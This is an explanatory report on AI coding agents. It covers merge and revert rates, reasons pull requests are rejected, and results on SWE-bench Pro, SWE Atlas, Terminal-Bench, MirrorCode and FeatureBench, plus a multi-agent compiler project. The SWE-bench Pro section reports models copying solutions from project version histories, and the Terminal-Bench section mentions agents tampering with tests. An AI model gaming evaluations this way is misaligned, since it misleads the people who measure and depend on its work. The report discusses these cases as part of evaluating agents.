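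None of these categories is the same as boilerplate, since a "new feature" may be a standard endpoint or a pricing rule nobody has written before. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) come closer in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which uses 24 finer categories. They collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025. Agents wrote 9,428 of these, and developers merged 77% of them, compared with about 85% of the requests written by people. The researchers used software to group the agents' requests by topic, and the topic was right for 87 of the 100 they sampled and checked.

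Merge rates were mostly above 80% for dependency updates, documentation, typing errors, build scripts and licence files. They were roughly 60% to 80% for user interfaces, logging, type checking, translations and new functions. The lowest rates, below about 60% for at least part of the period, were for connecting a program to a language model, evaluating machine-learning models, and changing templates or schemas in JSON, a common text format for structured data. This order largely fits the definition of boilerplate, except that JSON templates look like routine configuration. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that other parts of a program depend on the exact structure of such files, so a small edit to one can break code elsewhere.

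The advantage of routine work was not stable, however. The researchers divided the period of agent use in each repository into four equal parts, and by the last part many categories had converged on merge rates between 60% and 75%. The rate for tests had fallen sharply, and the rate for new functions had risen. Reviewers may have become stricter about routine changes, or developers may have started delegating harder ones, but merge rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

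The rates also depend heavily on the repository. Developers in this sample merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's. After a statistical adjustment for differences between repositories, Claude Code's rate was higher, at 84% compared with 74% for Codex, though that difference could be due to chance. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, Claude Code's rate was 59%. Both samples end before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

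### Why developers reject pull requests

An unmerged pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected requests, spread across the five agents, and could still find 562 of them online. They gave each one a main reason:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No person reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
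| It failed the automated build or tests | 99 |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 |
| The code was incorrect | 19 |
| The code was incomplete | 15 |
| It contained only set-up or trial changes | 13 |
| The agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| The description misstated the task | 7 |
| There was a licensing problem | 4 |
| It targeted the wrong branch (version) of the code | 2 |

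Two thirds of the rejections were for the two most common reasons, which are unrelated to whether the code worked. Only 133 requests, or 24%, were rejected because of a visible defect in the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes a somewhat larger share, 36% of 353 rejections, to failures by the agent. Another 31% had causes in the project's workflow, and the remaining 33% had no visible explanation. Both results suggest that the merge rate understates how often agents wrote usable code.

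### What a merge rate cannot show

Other biases make agents look better than they are. Developers choose what to delegate, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common jobs for agents. The human merge rate of 85% covers all the work people did themselves, including tasks they preferred not to delegate. If agents had received the same mix of tasks, the gap of eight percentage points would probably have been wider.

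A merge may also follow only a brief look at the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Requests written with an agent's help changed a median of 93 lines and took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 52 lines and 9.7 hours for human ones. Half of these repositories have at most three people submitting pull requests, so the developer who ran the agent may often have approved the result too. In that case, the merge reflects only the judgment of the person who submitted the code.

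It is harder to establish whether code causes problems after it is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with the same number from humans and found that the agents' requests were no more likely to introduce bugs. They searched for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced them. The tool they used is unreliable, and its errors could easily hide a real difference. In an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it missed a third of the changes that had caused one.

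*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measures a clearer outcome, whether developers reverted (undid) a change within 90 days. Among 26,283 merged pull requests, developers reverted Codex's at about half the rate of human-written ones and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ measurably from the human rate. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents, whose code needed more corrective maintenance than human code across 182 repositories.

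Both findings can be true, because a developer may repair a small fault without undoing the whole change. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in this literature to differences in measurement. Some researchers track single lines and others whole pull requests, over periods ranging from three days to more than five months. Merged agent code is probably seldom bad enough to withdraw, but it may need more small repairs.

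### Exact formats and the Waterloo benchmark

Structured output, such as configuration files and data exchanged between programs, has to follow a format exactly. The University of Waterloo's press release *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* (17 March 2026) reports that the best models are about 75% accurate at producing it, which appears to contradict the idea that this work seems ideal for a machine.

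The underlying study does not support the headline. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that answered each question once, rather than coding agents that could run their output and correct it. The commercial models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old by the time of the press release. The 75% is also an average of partial credit. For text formats, a fifth of the score depends on whether a program can read the output, and the rest on how many of the required elements it contains. An average of 75% could mean that a quarter of the answers failed completely, or that nearly every answer lacked a few fields.

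The average also covers 18 different formats. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 98 and 100 when writing JSON, CSV and YAML from a description, and these common formats matter most for boilerplate. It scored 90 on TOML, another configuration format, and 70 on XML. Code that draws pictures, such as Mermaid diagrams, did much to lower the average, with every model scoring below 50 on it.

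Newer models rarely break a format, but they can still fill it with wrong values. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6 followed the requested schema 98.8% of the time. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text into JSON and checked every value. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were correct in every field.

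This test was stricter than most programming work because the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and counted "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American". It also measured reading comprehension more than coding. Still, the gap between format and content applies to configuration files. A program will reject a file with a missing bracket, but it will accept one that makes customers wait 300 seconds for a payment page instead of 30. Somebody therefore has to check the choice of number, even though the format is boilerplate that can be checked automatically.

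### Error handling and copied flaws

Error handling is also less routine than it looks. Most languages have a standard construction that tries an operation and specifies what to do if it fails, and a model can write it easily. But the right response to a failure depends on the needs of the business. If the shop's payment provider doesn't answer, trying again might charge the customer twice, and giving up might lose the order. Code that catches the error and carries on as if nothing had happened is worse than code that crashes, because it hides the failure.

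Tests would catch many such mistakes, but they often don't cover this code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that tests failed to cover 86% of the error-handling constructions in agents' Java changes and 81% in their Python changes. Half of the agents' pull requests that altered tested code included no changes to the tests. When agents did add or change tests alongside the code, the tests improved coverage of the agents' changes in only 36% of the Java cases and 23% of the Python ones. People also neglect to test error handling, so these figures don't show that agents are worse at it. But with so little of this code tested, a passing test suite is weak evidence that it works, and a reviewer has to read it.

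Models are good at boilerplate because they copy, but copying also spreads old mistakes. Public code contains many examples written before a library changed or a security weakness became known, and a model may reproduce them because they are common. The same can happen within a repository. If an agent uses the shop's delete endpoint as the pattern for forty others, all forty will also lack the ownership check. Because the endpoints look consistent, a reviewer is less likely to notice the omission.

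*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Agents' code introduced more security weaknesses than human code, and more outside libraries with known vulnerabilities. Outdated libraries are easier to catch automatically, because a scanner can check each version against public vulnerability lists and block the merge. Catching a missing ownership check usually requires its own test, in which one customer tries to delete another's order. Once the first endpoint has such a test, an agent can copy it to the other forty along with the code.

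## Bug fixes, tests, refactoring and migrations

Once the online shop has a test in which one customer tries to delete another's order, an agent can run it, see that the endpoint is unsafe, and keep editing until the test passes. Much of the work on existing programs can be set up this way. A bounded change is a change to an existing program for which someone can say in advance what will count as success. The voucher repair was a bounded change, but making the checkout page more pleasant is not, because nobody can say beforehand which page would satisfy the request.

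Bounded changes are usually harder than boilerplate because the agent can't rely on convention for the code and has to find out how the particular program works. But they often come with a way to check whether the result is correct, or a developer can easily create one.

### How to check each kind of change

A bug fix needs a test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the fixed one, and the rest of the test suite helps catch anything the fix breaks elsewhere. These tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. For example, if a test reloads an online shop's checkout page only once, a fix that fails on the second reload will still pass.

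New tests need a different check, because a test can pass without checking anything useful. In mutation testing, a tool puts small deliberate faults into the program, and the tests must fail on each faulty version. Suppose the shop charges no delivery fee on orders of 50 euros or more:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

A test with an order of 80 euros and another with an order of 20 both pass. They still pass if the mutation testing tool changes `>=` to `>`, so they would miss a mistake that charges customers who spend exactly 50 euros. A test with an order of exactly 50 catches it. Mutation testing can't show that the rule is right. If the shop's management had set the limit at 60 euros, an agent that derived its tests from this code would have recorded the incorrect limit of 50 as the expected result.

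Refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so every test that passed before must still pass afterwards. An agent that changes nothing also meets this standard, so someone has to check separately that the refactoring achieved its purpose. For example, if the aim was to replace nine copies of a price calculation with one function, searching for leftover copies would be enough.

A migration moves a program to another language, library or platform. To check the new version, a developer runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The old program supplies the expected results, so nobody has to work them out by hand and a computer can compare millions of cases. A faithful copy also reproduces the old program's faults, such as rounding sales tax wrongly, and somebody has to decide whether to keep them.

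### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro applies the check for bug fixes to a large set of tasks. The data company Scale AI built it as a harder alternative to SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories. Scale searched these for consecutive versions where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The original developers' solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The agent receives a task description to which people have added missing requirements. It solves the task if the tests that failed on the old version now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

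Scale tried to choose tasks that models had not seen in training. The 731 public tasks come from repositories whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and another 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. In Scale's first tests, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks but only 14.9% of the private ones. The private code may be harder, but the drop suggests that public scores may not carry over to companies' own programs.

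The highest published SWE-bench Pro scores come from the companies that make the models. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 80.3% for that model, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top score on Scale's own leaderboard, which covers different models, is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Neither list includes the newest models. Morph's *Terminal-Bench 2* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had no SWE-bench Pro score.

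OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score rose 57 percentage points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Part of this rise probably comes from looser test conditions. GPT-5 scored the original 23.3%, but the same model has 41.8% on Scale's current leaderboard at its high reasoning setting. Scale limited some runs to 50 turns and capped their cost, and allowed others 250 turns with no cost cap. If that explains the difference between GPT-5's two scores, about a third of the rise did not come from better models.

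OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to each repository investigated them, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task and found 249 broken. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Some descriptions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

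These findings imply a rough ceiling of 75% for an agent that works only from the description and the code, though it could score higher by guessing the hidden demands correctly. The engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4%, the main problem was lenient tests, which raise a score. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, had faults that tend to make good solutions fail. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, based on an audit of the whole set, rates 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, which puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%.

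Fable 5's 80.3% is already in that region, so higher scores would reveal little about skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from the projects' version histories. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark either. The scores still support the weaker conclusion that agents in mid-2026 could solve most well-described problems of this size.

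### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's shared code, may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated test, and asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

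The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, somewhat more than half the rate for human patches.

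Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring project conventions, which another round of editing could probably fix. Other patches passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem. In the delegation formula, a style fault adds a few minutes to C, but an unnoticed functional fault incurs L. METR found that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved quality, while GPT-5's patches were clearly worse in quality than those from Anthropic's models.

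The comparison put agents at a disadvantage in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR says better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The exact rate is out of date, since the newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It also may not apply to larger changes, since the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

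More recent evidence suggests that a gap remains. Cognition, which makes Devin, built FrontierCode to test demanding tasks under production standards. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, while Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The two benchmarks' tasks also differ in difficulty, so the stricter standard doesn't explain the whole difference in scores.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports November results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an open-source project could accept the agent's patch. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High setting and $44.70 at Max, but it scored lower at Max than at the setting just below Max. Even the best model produced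 an unacceptable patch about half the time, though Cognition chose the tasks for their difficulty.

### Tests and refactoring in SWE Atlas

Scale's SWE Atlas covers work that SWE-bench Pro leaves out. In its 284 tasks, agents answer questions about a repository, write missing tests or refactor code. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that the best systems scored between 40% and 50% in May 2026.

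For the questions, a grader compares each answer with a list of points it should contain. A typical question asks how the parts of a system interact or why a feature behaves strangely. GPT models tended to run experiments but leave parts of the question unanswered. Claude models often reasoned from the code without running it, even when the question required evidence from a running program. Models have clearly improved on this part since May. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62% on it, compared with 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

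In the test-writing part, the agent must find the right place for new tests, follow the repository's conventions and write tests that fail on deliberately broken code. The best scores in May were in the mid-40s. The most common failure was a test like the one with the 80-euro order, which passes on both working and broken code. Agents that wrote more tests missed more of the deliberate faults, and among models run in the same harness, the best one wrote the fewest tests on average. A developer who asks for "thorough tests" and receives sixty should run a mutation tool before trusting them, because it is easy to raise the number of tests and the share of code they run without catching more mistakes.

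The refactoring tasks are large, with reference solutions that change roughly 215 lines in seven files. That is about twice as many lines and 1.7 times as many files as in SWE-bench Pro. The best scores were just under 50%. Most agents kept the existing tests passing but didn't finish the refactoring. They changed a function in one place and missed other places that needed the same change, or left unused code behind. Some also simplified the main case but broke a rare one.

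How serious a missed spot is depends on the language. If an agent adds a required input to a function in Go, the compiler rejects every call that lacks it, which gives the agent a complete list of the calls left to fix. In Python, the error appears only when the program runs the outdated call. No compiler will report a forgotten copy of the price calculation in either language, because the copy still works. It becomes a fault only when somebody changes the price rule in the new function and believes the change applies everywhere.

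Siegel also reports that, given three attempts at each task, the agents were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed every time. If every attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, the ratio would be about nine, so the agents were fairly consistent, as in METR's time-horizon data. A single success is still weak evidence that the next attempt will work.

### Terminal-Bench

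Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of jobs done on the command line. Each task has its own computer environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). The tests check only the final state of the machine, so the agent may reach it by any method. Since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate environment from the agent's, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with them.

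For version 4.0, the latest, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public. They repaired 19 others and gave agents eight hours for every task, so that slow computers or tight limits would rarely determine the result. They also adopted version numbers that show whether old runs remain comparable. Changing a task or its environment requires new runs, while changing only the tests requires regrading the old ones.

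The best models score close to the maximum on the older version 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on 1 October, with 87.6%. The table compares two OpenAI models' scores on that list with their version 4.0 scores, which Artificial Analysis reported in September.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | 37% |

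GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on the older version but 19 points apart on the newer one. The older version's tasks were too easy to show the difference. A developer who only needs help with tasks like those could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

Small score differences on version 4.0 mean little because it has only 66 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* explains that the leaderboard's margins reflect only the variation between repeated runs. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, a different set of 66 could raise or lower GPT-6 Astra's 56% score by as much as 12 points.

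### What successful runs have in common

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines what agents do differently when they succeed, which scores don't show. It covers 9,374 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight harnesses. Nearly every agent attempted every task, so the study could compare successes and failures on the same task.

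When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter than the successful ones. Earlier studies had found that failed runs were longer and treated length as a warning sign, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. A developer who stops an agent only because it is taking a long time may therefore stop a run that is going well.

How an agent uses its steps is a better guide to success than how many it takes. Agents that read the relevant code before editing and spent more effort on checking their work succeeded more often. In one task, changing a single line was enough to stop a program from losing decimal places. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit and ran several checks in 37 steps. GPT-4 took 36 steps in the same harness and found the right file, but it edited the code many times, introduced 28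 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

This doesn't prove that more checking would make up for a weak model. Each agent used much the same approach on easy and hard tasks, so the effect of checking can't be separated from the effect of skill, and a stronger model may simply check more and also write better repairs. Still, a developer can easily ask an agent to write a failing test that reproduces a fault before changing any code, and the test is useful whether or not the request improves the repair.

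In a study of 1,794 command-line runs, Zhao and colleagues found that most decisive errors were epistemic, meaning that the agent misunderstood the task or the state of the machine. Such an agent can write good code for the wrong problem. These errors tend to come early in a run, so early checks would help most. Newer models may fail for different reasons, however.

Some tasks looked easy, but no agent solved them. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by all the agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied and 55 by none. Twelve of the 55 needed a change of at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. One of the twelve, which the developers fixed in three lines, was a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution internally and stores the original value separately.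 When a user saved a chart, the library saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled each time the user saved and reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800.

The best agent found the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the agents did not understand how the parts of the program fit together. This explanation fits the Matplotlib case well, but faulty tests could explain some of the others. Repairs in the twelve tasks had to pass about twice as many tests as repairs in equally small tasks that every agent solved, and SWE-bench Verified is known to contain tests that reject correct repairs.

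The study also found that the model mattered more than the harness. Two agents tended to solve more of the same tasks when they shared a model than when they shared a harness, and the differences between harnesses shrank as models improved. Siegel's results suggest that the harness still matters, at least for open-ended work. Models that ran in their own company's harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, searched and tested 1.5 to 2 times as much as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher. The results may differ partly because a bug report in SWE-bench Verified already points the agent towards the fault, while a harness that encourages exploration is more useful for answering a question about a whole system.

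### Migrations and the old program as a check

Migrations should suit agents well, because much of the work can be checked automatically against the old program. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with helping its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", and WaveSpeed's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped* relays a report that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Both accounts are promotional, and neither the size nor the speed of a migration is evidence that the new code is correct.

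People couldn't have checked a change of that size by reading it. Far fewer than 50 million lines may have changed, since a migration often touches only the code that uses an old library. But if a tenth of the lines changed, a reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Confidence in such a migration has to come almost entirely from automatic checks, so a useful account would describe which checks the company ran, how many differences they found and what went wrong after the switch.

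Comparing a migrated program with the old one can show that differences are rare but cannot rule them out. Suppose the online shop migrates its price calculation and runs n past orders through both versions without finding a difference. If the new version were wrong on a share q of orders, the chance of seeing no difference would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After 300,000 matching orders, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than one order in 100,000. With a million orders a year, that still allows for up to ten wrong prices a year.

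The calculation assumes that future orders resemble the ones in the test. If all 300,000 came from the autumn, they include no orders from 29 February or the January sale, so the test would not reveal a fault in either case, however many autumn orders matched. The developer has to look through the old code for such special cases and write inputs for them, and an agent can help with this.

Matching outputs are also not enough if the program does more than return a result. The old checkout may also reduce the stock count, send a confirmation email and write a record for the accounts department. Comparing only prices would miss a new version that sends every email twice. To catch this, the shop can run live orders through both programs for a few weeks, with only the old one acting on them. It can then compare every message and database change the new program would have made with what the old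 one did.

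## Large programs built to a fixed specification

The old checkout program used to check a migration is also a nearly complete specification for the new one. A developer who is unsure how it treats a returned order can run one through it and see the result. Even a very large program can leave few decisions open if it has such a specification. Suppose the online shop needs to read payment files from forty banks, each with its own published format. The code may run to 20,000 lines, but the formats settle what nearly every field means. A loyalty scheme might need only 300 lines, yet somebody has to decide whether points expire, whether a returned order cancels them, and what happens if the customer has already spent them.

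The developer of the payment reader still has to choose how to divide the code into parts. That choice affects how easy the program is to maintain, but not whether its results are right.

### Why long tasks ought to fail

Even when the specification leaves no decisions to the agent, length alone should make errors more likely. If a job has 100 independent steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%. The agent would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of finishing all 1,000 without an error.

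This arithmetic assumes that every error stays in the program. With tests, the agent can notice an error and try the step again. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and m the share of wrong attempts that the tests miss. An attempt is then right with probability p, or wrong and unnoticed with probability (1 − p)m. Otherwise the agent notices the error and makes another attempt. The chance that a finished step is wrong is therefore

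r = (1 − p)m / [p + (1 − p)m]

and the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table shows this chance when p is 99%.

| Steps | No tests | Tests catch 90% of errors | Tests catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 36% |

Tests that catch 90% of errors let the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A model that made a tenth as many errors could take about that many steps without tests.

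Retries also depend on saved progress. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent that had to start over after every error would need about 2.3 million step attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps, even if it noticed each error at once. If it can return to the last working version in the repository's history, it needs about 1,010. Agents on long jobs also need written notes, because the work soon outgrows the context window.

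The formula is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that retries are independent, but models tend to fail consistently at some things, and one step beyond the model's ability can stop the whole job. It also assumes that a finished step keeps working, but in a real program a new feature can break an old one, so an agent has to rerun the old tests after every change.

### Rebuilding existing programs

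Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether agents can build a whole program whose behaviour is already fixed. The agent has to recreate one of 25 existing programs, ranging from small file utilities to programming-language interpreters and cryptography tools. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in June, estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months to recreate without AI.

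The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it can't read the code or use the internet. It also receives the documentation and some of the tests. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of them so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. The new program is scored on a separate system that doesn't have the original, so it can't call the original to get the output.

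At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%.

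The best-documented case is gotree, a tool with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, with no human help. Epoch and METR estimate that an engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks, a range too wide to support a precise claim about savings. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a command that edits dates. Most gotree users would never notice the difference, but these versions did not solve the task under the benchmark's strict rule.

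The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, but the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark, reports that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. They could both be right if the new pkl, like the new gotree, missed a few tests and so didn't count as solved under the strict rule.

Line counts are only a rough guide to the size of these jobs. Clark lists one target, qsv_select, at 87,000 lines, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The count presumably covers the whole toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

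Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. They could run the original program in these cases too, but that helps only with inputs the agent thinks to try. Ruff was probably hard because it has to handle an enormous variety of code, and its documentation can't describe every case.

Because the original programs are open source, some of the agents' success may come from memorised code. Epoch tested for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Epoch concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

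One attempt at a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many older benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

Newer models still often fail at the related task of translating an existing program into another language, such as from COBOL to Java, without changing its behaviour. On Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% at about $44 per test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61.

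### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler for the programming language C is a much larger job with an equally firm specification. A published standard defines the language, and good test suites already exist. GCC, a free compiler in use for decades, provides a reference result for almost any C program.

In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote such a compiler from scratch in Rust. Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, though the model had very probably seen open-source compilers in training.

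An average session therefore added about 50 lines to the final program, less than half the number that a typical SWE-bench Pro solution changes. In that sense, the compiler was a long series of bounded changes. The agents also discarded or rewrote a lot of code. They generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line in the final program. If a line of code takes 10 to 15 tokens, the finished program made up only about 1% of that output, and the rest included reasoning, commands and discarded attempts.

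No agent directed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a job by writing a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version control software made the second agent choose another. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches.

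Carlini wrote none of the compiler but did a lot of supporting work, which the $20,000 doesn't include. The initial instructions set the goals and a few design points. Carlini then found test suites, wrote programs to check the results, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automated checks on every change.

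The most useful of these additions solved a problem with Linux, the operating system the compiler had to build. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so sixteen agents can work on sixteen different failures. But Linux is one huge program that either runs or doesn't, so all the agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini's solution was to compile most of Linux's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, the agent moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again until it found the faulty one. If halving the selection each time always worked, the agent could find one bad file among a thousand in ten rounds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agent also had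 to search for pairs. The method divided one large pass-or-fail test into many small ones, so the agents could work in parallel again.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, as well as well-known programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But several defects remained:

- It can't produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Its version takes up more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it uses GCC for that stage.
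- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- Some C programs don't compile.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all its optimisations on and all of GCC's off.

Weak tests don't explain all of these defects. A size limit is easy to check, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects without fully succeeding. The remaining problems seem to have been close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. That is high praise for two weeks of automated work, but the compiler is not a suitable replacement for GCC.

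### New features in existing programs

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on much smaller jobs. The benchmark has 200 tasks from 24 Python repositories, and the average task requires 790 lines of code across about 16 files (Paper Notes, *FeatureBench*). GPT-5.1-Codex completed 12.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11.0%, although it solved 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench.

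To make a task, the researchers' software starts with a working program and records which functions run during each test. It then removes the code behind one feature while leaving anything the rest of the program needs. The remaining features must still pass their tests, the removed feature must fail its own, and restoring the code must make everything pass again. The agent has to write the missing feature, in some tasks inside the existing repository and in others from scratch.

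Many of the failures were partial successes. Opus 4.5 passed an average of 43% of the tests for each missing feature, but a task counts as complete only if every test passes. The task descriptions specified each function's name, inputs and outputs, so vague requests are not the main explanation for the low scores.

Some of the descriptions may still have been incomplete. The software derived them from the removed code and its comments, and a language model wrote the explanation where comments were missing. Restoring the original code proves that the tests can pass, but not that the description covers everything they check. Many SWE-bench Pro tasks had this kind of fault.

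Zhou and colleagues also wanted to challenge the best agents, so they kept only tasks with more than 100 missing lines and at least ten tests. The 11% is therefore not a success rate for features in general. It is out of date too, because the models are from late 2025.

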